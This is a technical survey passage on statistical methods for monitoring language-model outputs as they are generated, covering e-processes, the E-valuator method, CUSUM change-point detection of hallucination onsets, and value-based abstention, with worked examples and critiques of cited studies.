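*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new reading, at odds that would be fair if the response were right. In the sure-or-unsure example, a suitable bet triples the stake on an unsure token and halves it on a sure one. In a right response, 20% of tokens are unsure, so the average return is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the gambler expects to gain nothing. In a wrong response, 60% are unsure and the average return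 is 2. The gambler reinvests everything each time, and a large fortune is evidence that the response is not right.

The gambler's fortune is an *e-process*, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the starting hypothesis is true. The bet in the example pays the likelihood ratio because, when each hypothesis has one known distribution, this bet makes the logarithm of the fortune grow fastest on average when the response is wrong.

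*Ville's inequality* turns a fortune into an alarm. If $M_t$ is an e-process, then for a response that is in fact right,

$$\Pr(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } t) \le \alpha$$

Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 20, which happens with probability $r$. The expected fortune at the stop is at least $20r$ but can't exceed 1, so $r$ is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate per response at or below 5%, however long the response runs and however often the monitor checks it. Ramdas and Wang note in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that this extends an ordinary bound for a single moment to all moments at once.

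The threshold of 20 is close to Wald's 18 because it comes from the same formula with $\beta$ set to zero. A test that never clears a response needs only 0.11 nats more evidence before it raises an alarm. When the maximum length of a response is known, the threshold can sometimes be lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a threshold between 1 and $1/\alpha$ that has the same guarantee up to a fixed length, provided the behaviour of the process on right responses is known.

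### E-valuator

For language models, the distributions $p$ and $q$ are unknown, so a monitor has to learn the betting odds from examples. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this while still controlling false alarms. It monitors agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps such as a web search, a calculation or a line of reasoning. After each step, a second model, the *verifier*, gives the work so far a score $S_t$. The method tests the hypothesis that the run will end in a correct answer, and the only label it needs for each example run is whether the final answer was correct.

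The evidence at step $t$ is the likelihood ratio for all the scores so far, taken together:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{wrong}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{right}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

This avoids the independence assumption, but estimating two distributions over whole sequences directly would be very difficult. Sadhuka and colleagues use a shortcut from Bayes' rule. They train a simple classifier for each step to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If $g_t$ is its predicted probability of success and $\pi$ is the share of runs that succeed overall, then

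$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after three steps the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure are then 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.6/0.4, a correction that MTRE leaves out, removes the effect of the base rate and gives an evidence ratio of 6.

An estimated ratio is not a true e-process, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees a limit on false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold from data. They take successful runs that were not used to train the classifiers and record the highest value that $M_t$ reached in each. A threshold that only 10% of successful runs ever exceed has a false-alarm rate of 10% per run, whatever the length of the runs. Because a limited sample might be unrepresentative, the method adds a safety margin to the threshold. With 100 successful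 runs, a 10% target and 95% confidence, it picks a value that only four of the 100 exceeded. This procedure controls false alarms for any score, even a bad one, but speed and recall depend on the likelihood ratio.

The experiments used six datasets. Three contain mathematical problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME competition problems), and the other three contain questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), medical knowledge (MedQA) or academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. For the tool-using systems, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the chance of success after each tool call. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was a *process reward model*, a model trained to judge reasoning steps. A fifth of each dataset was used for calibration and the rest for testing.

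E-valuator kept false alarms below the target on all six datasets. With a version of Ville's threshold applied to the same estimated ratios, false alarms exceeded the target on four, which confirms that estimation error matters in practice. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness for Mistral 7B on MATH. With the $1/\alpha$ threshold, false alarms exceeded the targets of 5% and 10%, the strict settings that a user would most want to rely on.

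Improving the verifier's probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example of a verifier that puts the chance of success at 0.5% for 99% of runs and at 50% for the remaining 1%, and both estimates are correct on average. A rule that stops only runs below 1% would still stop about half of the successful runs, because the first group is so large that it contains that many.

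On HotpotQA, with a false-alarm target of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. The verifier's raw score caught 84% of the failing runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones. On MATH, with a target of 30%, failing runs averaged 5.5 steps under E-valuator and at least 6.8 under the alternatives. One alternative was a plain threshold calibrated in the same way, although Schirmer and colleagues found such a threshold competitive. These targets are far looser than most users would accept, since few would keep a monitor that interrupts nearly a third of good answers.

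Much of this is because the verifiers are weak. Their AUROC, averaged over steps and runs, ranged from 0.59 on MMLU-Pro to 0.70 on MedQA, and no method of combining their scores can add information that the scores lack.

Stopping bad runs early also saves computation. On MATH, letting every run finish took 381,804 tokens and gave an accuracy of 57%. E-valuator used 84% of those tokens and reached 49%, while the alternatives needed more than 98% for similar accuracy. Stopping a run that would have failed doesn't lower accuracy, so the whole eight-point loss comes from false alarms. E-valuator cut off about 14% of the runs that would have succeeded in order to save 16% of the tokens. That is worthwhile only if the system uses the saved tokens for something useful, such as a second attempt, which Sadhuka and colleagues suggest but did not try.

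Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first step matters a great deal. The verifier could also be detecting hard problems, in which case the alarm would depend more on the problem than on anything the agent has done. Comparing runs on the same problem would separate the two explanations.

### Replacing the verifier with a probe

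E-valuator accepts scores from any source, so a probe on the model's hidden states could replace the verifier, which would avoid running a second model alongside the first. Nobody in these studies has tried this, and it would take more than replacing the verifier's scores with the probe's.

The probe would have to predict the outcome before the answer appears. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is possible to some extent. Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times. In responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states from those tokens predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be correct. That is higher than the AUROC of any of E-valuator's verifiers, though the task was different and there were only 412 responses. However, a classifier given only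 the text of the same 48 tokens reached 0.770, so the hidden states had no clear advantage.

Internal signals that take less computation than a verifier seem to perform worse. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced their verifier, a process reward model, with the lowest log-probability in each reasoning step, recall fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm target of about 30%. A probe would need to come much closer to the verifier's recall for the reduced computation to be worthwhile.

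E-valuator is harder to apply to tokens than to steps because it trains a separate classifier for every step, and each one takes all the earlier scores as input. That is manageable for an agent that takes ten steps, but at token 500 of a response the classifier would have 500 inputs, and only responses that last that long could help to train it. A practical version would probably test once per sentence, or summarise the earlier scores in a few numbers such as their mean and maximum. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a rule that watches for expressions of uncertainty and cuts off reasoning about ill-posed questions. It found that infrequent checks saved computation but could miss traces that ended early.

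Sadhuka and colleagues mention another option, which is to assume that scores are independent from step to step. This would allow an exact e-process and make Ville's threshold valid again. But the assumption is plainly false for hidden states, so the guarantee would not be exact in practice.

The method would also need three separate sets of labelled responses to train the probe, train the step classifiers and set the threshold. A probe performs better on its own training data than on new responses, so a threshold based on that data would be too low or too high for real use. Because hidden states differ between models, the operator would have to repeat all three steps whenever the model changes.

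Labeling a whole response right or wrong limits where such a monitor is useful. The label is clear for a mathematical problem with one final answer, and an alarm in the second line is useful even if the first real mistake comes in the tenth. It works poorly for a biography with thirty correct facts and one invented date. If a single error makes the whole response "wrong", most long responses are wrong, and a reader learns little from the warning. The monitor may also miss the invented date. The tokens before it come from the same distribution as those in a fully correct biography, so they push the running total down, and a three-token date may be too short to bring it back up to the alarm threshold.

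## Treating the start of a hallucination as a change-point

Wald's test keeps all past evidence in its running total. With the sure-or-unsure signal, 300 faithful tokens at the start of a biography lower that total to about −100 on average, and an invented date of three unsure tokens raises it by only 3.3. The third approach fixes this by assuming that a response starts out faithful and begins to hallucinate at some unknown token, the onset, after which its signals follow a different distribution. The monitor has to detect the onset within as few tokens as possible and rarely raise an alarm before it.

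Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces it to Walter Shewhart's control charts and Wald's sequential analysis, and dates efficient procedures to the 1950s and 1960s. The best known is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

### A sequential test that keeps restarting

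CUSUM is Wald's test with the lower boundary at zero and one extra rule: whenever the total falls to that boundary, the monitor starts a new test instead of clearing the response. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of a reading $X_t$ on faithful tokens and $p_1$ its distribution on hallucinated ones. Then

$$\ell_t = \ln p_1(X_t) - \ln p_0(X_t)$$

is the log-likelihood ratio of token $t$, and the CUSUM total, which starts at zero, follows the rule

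$$S_t = \max(S_{t-1} + \ell_t,\; 0)$$

The alarm comes at the first token where this total reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose a hallucination begins at the fourth token and the threshold is 2.5:

| Token | Log-likelihood ratio | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 (onset) | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 (alarm) |

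CUSUM raises the alarm two tokens after the onset. The plain total has reached only 1.4 by then, because the first three tokens lowered it. After 300 faithful tokens, the plain total would be far below the threshold, while CUSUM would start from zero or a little above.

Resetting the sum at zero gives the same result as starting a sum at every possible onset and keeping the largest. At token 6, the sum is 2.4 if it starts at token 3, 2.7 if it starts at token 4 and 1.8 if it starts at token 5, so the statistic is 2.7. *Sequential Detection of Regime Changes in Neural Data* (2018), which applies CUSUM to the firing of brain cells, describes the statistic as the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible change points.

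The threshold $h$ sets the false-alarm rate. On faithful text, each restarted test has a probability of at most $e^{-h}$ of reaching $h$ before it falls back to zero, by the same argument that limited Wald's false alarms. It therefore takes at least $e^h$ tests, on average, until one raises a false alarm, and each test uses at least one token. So the *average run length* (ARL), the mean number of faithful tokens between false alarms, is at least $e^h$. A threshold of 2.5 guarantees an ARL of only 12 tokens, and guaranteeing 100 requires a threshold of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. After the onset, the total rises by an average of $D$ nats per token, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p_1$ from $p_0$, so it reaches $h$ after about $h/D$ tokens, or $\ln(\text{ARL})/D$.

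An e-process with a threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5% of responses, however long they run. A CUSUM with the equivalent threshold, $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, guarantees only 20 tokens between false alarms, because every token can start a new test. Adding up the risk over all 120 possible starting points in a 120-token response gives a threshold of $\ln(120 \times 20) \approx 7.8$, which limits false alarms to 5% of such responses. This threshold is 4.8 nats higher because the hallucination's starting point is unknown. With the sure-or-unsure signal, reaching it takes about 13 more hallucinated tokens.

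In change-point detection, comparing each token's score with a fixed threshold is called a *Shewhart chart*, which uses only the latest observation. Gong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection*, note that such charts can be good at detecting large changes but not small ones, to which CUSUM is sensitive. The choice between the first and third approaches therefore depends largely on how much evidence one token carries. If a single token provides five nats of evidence, summing over tokens adds little.

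### What "quickest" means

An average delay depends on where the onset falls and what the monitor has read before it. Three criteria handle this differently.

In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev treated the time of a change as random, with a known probability of the change occurring at each step, which here is a token. The aim is to minimize the average delay in detecting the change while capping the probability that the alarm comes before it. The best rule computes the probability that the change has already happened, given the observations so far, and raises an alarm when this passes a threshold. If a faithful token has a 0.44% chance of being followed by a hallucinated one, the odds against an onset at the next token start at 226 to 1. One unsure token cuts them to 75 to 1, and getting from 226 to 1 to even odds takes 5.4 nats of evidence in total.

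Gary Lorden (1971) assumed nothing about when the change comes and judged a rule by its worst case. Moshe Pollak (1985) softened this. For a stopping rule $\tau$ and an onset $\theta$, their measures are

$$J_L(\tau)=\sup_{\theta}\,\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\tau-\theta+1)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\theta-1}\big]$$

$$J_P(\tau)=\sup_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\tau-\theta \mid \tau\ge\theta\big]$$

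Lorden's measure of delay assumes the worst onset and the worst possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the statistic at zero when the hallucination starts, as in the table above. Pollak's measure also assumes the worst onset but averages over the histories in which the monitor has not yet raised an alarm. Under both measures, the ARL must be at least a chosen value $\gamma$.

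*A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) explains when Pollak's and Lorden's measures each apply. Pollak's suits a change that happens independently of the observations, such as a machine part breaking. Lorden's suits a change whose timing depends on earlier observations. Hallucination seems closer to the second case, because the text a model has already written can help cause it. For example, after writing "which opened on", a model needs to give a date, even if it hasn't learned the right one.

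Lorden proved that as $\gamma$ grows, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below $\ln \gamma / D$, and that CUSUM approaches this limit. George Moustakides (1986) showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion at any given ARL, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions. Tze Leung Lai (1998) extended the limit to dependent observations, replacing $D$ with the long-run average of the log-likelihood ratio of each reading given the earlier ones. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) describes a rule of Pollak's that is optimal under his criterion only in the limit of large $\gamma$.

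### Itkin's floor on the delay

Itkin applied this theory to RAGTruth in what is still the fullest study of hallucination as quickest change detection. The detectors use the same 33 features as Itkin's companion paper on multi-signal fusion: 20 text statistics, 7 entailment scores from DeBERTa, and 6 features based on log-probabilities and word ranks from TinyLlama, a small model. Neither DeBERTa nor TinyLlama wrote the responses, and the study does not use the hidden states of the models that did.

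The theory assumes that onsets are rare and that hallucinations last a while. To check this, Itkin modelled the labels as a *Markov chain*, in which each token's label depends only on the label before it. Based on counts of neighbouring tokens in the training data, the probability that a faithful token is followed by a hallucinated one (the onset hazard) is 0.0044, and the probability that a hallucinated token is followed by another (the persistence) is 0.907. The average hallucinated span is then $1/(1-0.907) \approx 11$ tokens.

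The onset hazard looks about right. Over 120 tokens it implies that 41% of responses contain a hallucination, and the true share in the test data is 35%. Conditioning the chain on the previous four labels instead of one improves its log-likelihood by less than 1%. Itkin concludes that the simple chain "is the dynamics", which is too strong, because the chain implies that span lengths follow a geometric distribution. The companion paper's spans, measured in words, have a mean of 9.4 and a median of 5, while a geometric distribution with that mean has a median of 7. Real hallucinations therefore include more short spans than the chain predicts, and a monitor has little time to detect these.

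The floor itself does not depend on the chain. It needs only $D$, which Itkin estimates at 3.5 nats per token:

$$\text{delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \gamma}{D} = \frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens at an ARL of 100}$$

At ARLs of 50 and 200, the formula gives 1.1 and 1.5 tokens. One version of Itkin's paper lists 0.9, 1.3 and 1.2 for the three settings, which can't be right because the floor must rise with the ARL. A later version corrects these values.

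These figures seem to count the onset token itself. Itkin also calculates the minimum delay for an oracle that can see the labels, for which $D$ is 4.6 nats, and gets 1.0 token. But this oracle raises its alarm at the onset, which is a delay of zero as delay was counted in the bridge example. If the figures do include the onset token, 1.3 tokens means that an ideal monitor would usually react to the first hallucinated token and sometimes need the second.

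An ARL of 100 is also lenient, since it corresponds to the false-alarm rate of 1% per token that would interrupt most clean responses. Limiting false alarms to 1% of responses requires an ARL near 12,000, which raises the floor to only $\ln 12{,}000 / 3.5 \approx 2.7$ tokens. Because the floor grows with the logarithm of the ARL, a 120-fold increase in the ARL only doubles the minimum delay, provided that each token really carries 3.5 nats.

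### The recurrent network as a learned CUSUM

CUSUM needs $p_0$ and $p_1$, and nobody knows these distributions for 33 features at once. Gong and colleagues avoid the problem by training a classifier. Suppose it gives each observation $x$ a score $\varphi(x)$, and training penalizes wrong scores with the logistic loss, on equal numbers of observations from before and after the change. The expected loss at $x$ is proportional to

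$$p_0(x)\ln\big(1+e^{\varphi(x)}\big) + p_1(x)\ln\big(1+e^{-\varphi(x)}\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\varphi(x)$ to zero gives $e^{\varphi(x)} = p_1(x)/p_0(x)$. The best possible score is the log-likelihood ratio, which CUSUM can add up without an explicit formula for either distribution. In the sure-or-unsure example, the ideal classifier gives an unsure token a 0.75 probability of being hallucinated. The corresponding log-odds are 1.10, the same increment as before.

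Gong and colleagues keep training their network as data arrive, so that it learns to distinguish the newest observations from a stored set of normal ones. They also subtract a small constant at every step so that the running total tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Itkin instead trains on labelled tokens in advance. *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) is a closer precedent for Itkin's method because it learned the likelihood ratio in advance from samples of both distributions and compared the resulting CUSUM with the exact one.

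Itkin's detector is a recurrent network that carries an internal summary from token to token and outputs a probability $\hat p_t$ that the current token is hallucinated. The claim that this is a "learned CUSUM" combines three existing results: Shiryaev's optimal rule raises an alarm when the probability that a change has occurred is high enough, training with the logistic loss recovers log-likelihood ratios, and a large enough recurrent network can approximate the calculation that updates the probability at each token. A well-trained network with a threshold should therefore approach the optimal detector.

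The weak link is the middle step. Gong and colleagues' result concerns a classifier that sees one observation at a time. A recurrent network sees the whole history, so its best output is the log-odds that the token is hallucinated given everything so far. By Bayes' rule, this splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p_t = \underbrace{\operatorname{logit}\,\Pr(\text{token } t \text{ hallucinated}\mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1})}_{\text{old evidence}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}}_{\text{new evidence}}$$

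Here $\operatorname{logit} p$ means $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the new evidence takes this simple form if readings are independent given the labels. Only the second part is a CUSUM increment, but one version of Itkin's detector sums the whole of $\operatorname{logit}\hat p_t$ minus a constant $k$, which centres it between its averages on faithful and hallucinated tokens.

Summing the network's log-odds counts evidence more than once. The last three increments in the table are 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1. If we ignore the small chance of switching labels, the log-odds rise to 0.9, 1.6 and then 2.7 above their starting point. These add up to 5.2, which includes the first token's evidence three times and the second token's twice. The constant $k$ removes the base rate but doesn't correct for this repetition.

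When increments repeat the same evidence, the usual relation between the threshold and the false-alarm rate no longer holds. Itkin's figures imply that raising the threshold by 0.73 would double the average run length (ARL) if the increments were independent. On real text, doubling the ARL takes an increase of about 16, some 22 times as much. Double counting is only part of the cause, because features that average over recent words also contribute. Itkin sets each threshold by counting alarms on clean text, which keeps the comparison between detectors fair, but the threshold no longer guarantees a particular false-alarm rate.

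Counting the same evidence repeatedly need not slow the monitor, since it inflates the total after the onset as well as before. But by Shiryaev's theorem, the threshold should be on the probability itself, so for an ideal network the extra sum is at best redundant. A cleaner design, which none of Itkin's detectors uses, would subtract the old evidence before summing. For example, if the network gives the previous token a probability of 0.10, the Markov chain predicts 0.095 for the next one. If the network then outputs 0.25, the new evidence is the difference in log-odds, about 1.16 nats, and CUSUM can add this without counting the old evidence again.

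### Why no score can beat the divergence

Any real score falls short of the true log-likelihood ratio, and Itkin gives a formula for what the shortfall costs. Let $Y$ be the increment that a score produces, with a negative average on faithful tokens and a positive one on hallucinated tokens. There is then one positive number $\omega$ for which the average of $e^{\omega Y}$ over faithful tokens equals 1. For independent increments and a high threshold, the ARL grows like $e^{\omega h}$ and the delay is about $h$ divided by the average increment after the onset. Combining the two gives

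$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{I}, \qquad I = \omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ is the average over hallucinated tokens. $I$ is the score's *information rate*, the evidence per token that it puts to use.

The proof that $I$ cannot exceed $D$ is short. Define a new function $r(x) = p_0(x)\,e^{\omega Y(x)}$. By the choice of $\omega$, it sums to 1 over all readings, so it is itself a probability distribution. The gap between the two rates is then

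$$D - I = \mathbb{E}_1\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} - \omega Y\right] = \mathbb{E}_1\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{r}\right]$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p_1$ from $r$, which is never negative. It is zero only if $r$ equals $p_1$, which means that $\omega Y$ is the true log-likelihood ratio. Itkin reaches the same result through the Donsker-Varadhan formula, a general identity for divergences.

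Suppose a monitor uses the sure-or-unsure signal but simply adds 1 for an unsure token and subtracts 1 for a sure one. On faithful text, $\omega$ solves $0.2e^{\omega} + 0.8e^{-\omega} = 1$, so $\omega = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The average increment on hallucinated tokens is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so $I$ is about 0.28 nats, compared with a $D$ of 0.38. At an ARL of 100, the $\pm 1$ weights raise the predicted delay from 12 tokens to about 17.

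Doubling every score halves $\omega$ and doubles the average increment, so $I$ stays the same. Rescaling a detector's confidence to improve its calibration therefore cannot speed up detection. The speed depends on how far apart the scores of faithful and hallucinated tokens lie, relative to their spread. If the scores on faithful tokens follow a normal distribution, $I$ grows with the square of that separation.

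Itkin's recurrent network has an information rate of 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. A flexible reshaping of its scores raised the rate only to 0.87. At 0.78 nats, the predicted delay is 5.9 tokens at an ARL of 100 and about 12 at an ARL of 12,000, which is longer than the average hallucinated span.

### Testing the assumptions

The floor of 1.3 tokens is based on the assumption that each token's features are new evidence, but they partly repeat evidence from earlier tokens. In Itkin's list, 12 of the 33 features explicitly carry information over time, such as averages over the last 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Every word in a sentence also shares the same basic entailment scores. If a 20-word sentence has a score suggesting that it contradicts the source, a monitor that adds up evidence word by word counts that score 20 times.

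Itkin acknowledges that this makes the floor too low, but calls the measured gap between the detectors and the floor a lower bound on the true gap. It should be an upper bound, because if the true floor is higher than 1.3 tokens, the detectors are closer to it than they appear.

Some features are also unavailable when the theory assumes the monitor reads them. DeBERTa scores complete sentences, so the score for a sentence's first word already depends on its last word. The token's relative position depends on the final length of the response. A live monitor would have to drop these features or wait for them, so neither the floor nor the measured delays quite describe detection during generation.

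The value of $D$ is uncertain too. The estimate of 3.5 nats comes from fitting a separate bell curve to each feature, which ignores how the features vary together. A CUSUM built from the same curves would come close to the floor if they described the data well, but it was the slowest detector Itkin tested. Differences in the average feature values account for only 0.40 nats. Under the fitted curves, the rest comes from differences in variance and shape.

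A nearest-neighbour estimate, which assumes no particular curve, gives 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Itkin takes this as confirmation, but this estimate may also be too high unless it excludes neighbours from the same response. It infers divergence by comparing how close hallucinated tokens lie to one another with how close they lie to faithful tokens, and nearby tokens within a span have similar features partly because those features overlap.

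One of Itkin's experiments suggests that a monitor cannot readily use the estimated divergence as evidence. For responses from Llama 2 7B, Itkin generated five alternative answers and added a feature for how strongly they contradicted each sentence. The feature raised the nearest-neighbour estimate of the divergence by 0.83 nats per token. But the retrained detector's information rate went from 0.57 to 0.53, a difference within the noise, and its delay did not improve.

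The theory also assumes a single change, after which the response stays hallucinated. The companion paper counts 1,305 hallucinated spans of two or more words in the test data, where 943 responses contain a hallucination, an average of about 1.4 such spans per hallucinated response. For a monitor that halts the response at its first alarm, only the first onset matters, and Itkin limits the analysis to that case. But if the hallucination is a three-token date, an alarm raised after the text has become true again is too late to prevent anything. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) studies a criterion that fits this better. It allows for several onsets and maximizes the probability of an alarm within a fixed window after one of them, while keeping the ARL above a limit. For the bridge date, the window would be three tokens. This work is general theory and has not yet been applied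 to language models.

Finally, Lorden's limit applies to very large ARLs, where detection takes many observations. At 1.3 tokens, averages have little time to settle. Itkin's fastest detector took 11.5 tokens at an ARL of 100, counting only the quarter of onsets that it caught. The formula for independent increments predicts 5.9 tokens, and the correction for dependent ones predicts about 126. The observed delay falls between these predictions, which differ by a factor of more than 20. The theory is therefore useful for showing what the delay depends on, but it can't yet predict how long the delay will be.

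### Related monitors, and monitoring across queries

Nobody appears to have repeated Itkin's analysis on the generating model's hidden states. Gupta and Buscaldi's onset classifier uses hidden states, but they report no delay at a fixed ARL. The closest result is in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), whose monitor computes a risk score at each token from activations in several layers. On average, the score passed a fixed threshold within 1.2 tokens of the first factual error, with a precision of 71.8% and a recall of 68.4% for hallucinated entities. Although similar to Itkin's floor, this figure is not comparable with it because *PoP* uses a plain threshold on different data and reports no false-alarm rate on faithful text. *PoP* notes that using the score to stop generation would require tracking false interruptions.

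Other studies apply CUSUM to signals from a model's next-token distribution, but with different targets. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it on the entropy of each reasoning step to detect when a model passes from uncertainty to confidence. This change is an improvement, though a confident model can still give a wrong answer.

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for text that degenerates into repetition. It argues that log-probability is the wrong signal because a model caught in a loop assigns high probability to its next token. Its alarm score gives most of its weight to repeated phrases, and a bet like the gambler's in the previous section turns the scores into evidence, with a reset as in CUSUM. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026)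 takes similar measurements over 64-token windows that overlap by half. It acknowledges that it has not proved the condition that would make its bets fair, so its statistic has no false-alarm guarantee.

Xie, who also worked on the neural CUSUM, argues for change detection on a larger scale, where each observation is a complete exchange (the prompt, the response and any feedback) and a score summarizes its reliability or safety. The change might be a rise in the hallucination rate after a model update or a revision of the documents that a search step uses. An alarm could prompt recalibration, a human review or the suspension of a feature.

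CUSUM's assumptions are easier to meet at this scale because a faulty update persists until someone fixes it, whereas an invented date ends after a few tokens. But detection takes many more observations. Suppose the share of responses with a hallucination doubles from 5% to 10%, and a perfect checker labels each one. Each response provides only about 0.02 nats of evidence on average, so with one false alarm per 10,000 responses, CUSUM would need around 450 responses to detect the rise.

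Exchanges also depend on each other, so Xie suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the past, as Lai's extension allows. Xie would monitor the observable record and treat internal states as an optional refinement, because they differ between models and operators often can't access them.

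## Deciding whether to stop, abstain or repair

The first three approaches end with an alarm, but the value of an alarm depends on what the system does next. The system should stop at an early sign of hallucination if a much stronger model can take over the question, but it may be better to let a doubtful answer continue if the only alternative is "I don't know". The fourth approach therefore assigns a value to each option and stops a response when continuing is worth less than stopping.

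### A reward for abstaining

Davidov and colleagues analyze this decision in the most detail. They treat generation as a series of choices and add one action, $\bot$, to the model's vocabulary. Choosing $\bot$, called *abstention*, ends the response and hands the question to a fallback, such as a person, a stronger model or a standard refusal. A finished answer earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Abstaining earns a fixed reward $r_\bot$, however much the model has already written.

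The *value* of an unfinished response is the average reward it will earn if the model simply carries on to the end. Only the final answer earns anything, so the value is the probability that this answer will be correct:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

The monitor abstains as soon as this value falls below $r_\bot$.

A fallback worth 0.3 could be a second model that gets 30% of such questions right, or it could be a plain refusal. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −0.43. An answer that is right with probability $p$ is then better than a refusal only if $p > 0.43(1-p)$, which requires $p$ to be above about 0.3.

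If the system abstains on a share $\alpha$ of questions, its average reward is

$$J = \alpha\, r_\bot + (1-\alpha)\, S$$

where $S$ is the *selective accuracy*, the accuracy on the questions it did answer.

### What waiting is worth

If the monitor uses the true values, its average reward is never lower than if it let every response finish, because it abandons a response only when the fallback is worth more. It also does at least as well as a system that decides from the prompt alone, since it makes the same decision at the start and can still abstain later.

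A monitor that keeps checking can do better than one that decides only at a fixed token, such as token 20. For example, a fallback may be worth 0.3 and a response 0.5 at token 20, with the response's value equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 by token 60. A monitor that decides only at token 20 keeps the response, for an average value of 0.5. A monitor that keeps checking abstains if the value falls to 0.1, which raises the average to (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

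Now suppose the value has dropped to 0.25 at token 10 because the model has started on an unpromising method. There is a 25% chance that it will detect the problem by token 20, which would raise the value to 0.7. Otherwise the value will fall to 0.1. The monitor that checks every token abstains at token 10 and receives a reward of 0.3. The monitor that waits until token 20 abstains only if the value falls, so its expected reward is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40.

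Davidov and colleagues prove that a fixed position can win only through recoveries of this kind. If $J_k$ is the reward from deciding only at token $k$, then

$$J_{\text{every token}} \;\ge\; J_k - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\tau < k\}\,(V_{k-1} - r_\bot)^+\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the token at which the monitor that checks every token abstains, $V_{k-1}$ is the value just before token $k$, and the plus sign replaces negative amounts with zero. The subtracted term is the *recovery surplus*. In the example it is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.10, which equals the difference between the two monitors. If responses never recover once their value drops below the fallback, the surplus is zero and checking every token is at least as good for any $k$.

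The rule abstains too early in the second example because $V$ assumes that the model will finish the response whatever happens. In fact, a monitor that continues can still abstain later. The standard solution to an optimal stopping problem takes this option into account:

$$W_t = \max\big(r_\bot,\; \mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] - c\big)$$

$W_t$ is the reward from making the best decisions from token $t$ onwards, and $c$ is the penalty for writing one more token. Waiting from token 10 to token 20 raises the expected reward by 0.10, so it is worthwhile if $c$ is less than 0.01.

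Davidov and colleagues' reward includes no such penalty. If generating more tokens isn't penalized, waiting can only add information, so the best time to decide is just before the response ends. The case for stopping early therefore depends on the time and computation it saves, which they measure separately.

They also prove that their rule is optimal among all abstention policies, but only if the underlying model already achieves the highest possible reward. Such a model would never get an answerable question wrong, so a monitor would have no errors to find.

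Another of their results limits how much reward early abstention can add. When the value crosses the threshold, abstaining is worth only slightly more than finishing. If no single token changes the value by more than 0.02, abandoning 40% of responses partway through raises the average reward by at most 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. Larger gains require sudden drops in value, or questions that the model had little chance of answering from the start.

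### Estimating the value from hidden states

In practice, the monitor has to estimate the value. Davidov and colleagues train a small probe on the hidden states of the model's final layer. They label every token in a training response by whether the final answer was correct. If 25 of 100 responses that pass through similar states end correctly, the training loss is lowest when the probe outputs 0.25 for those states. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the output should approach the true value.

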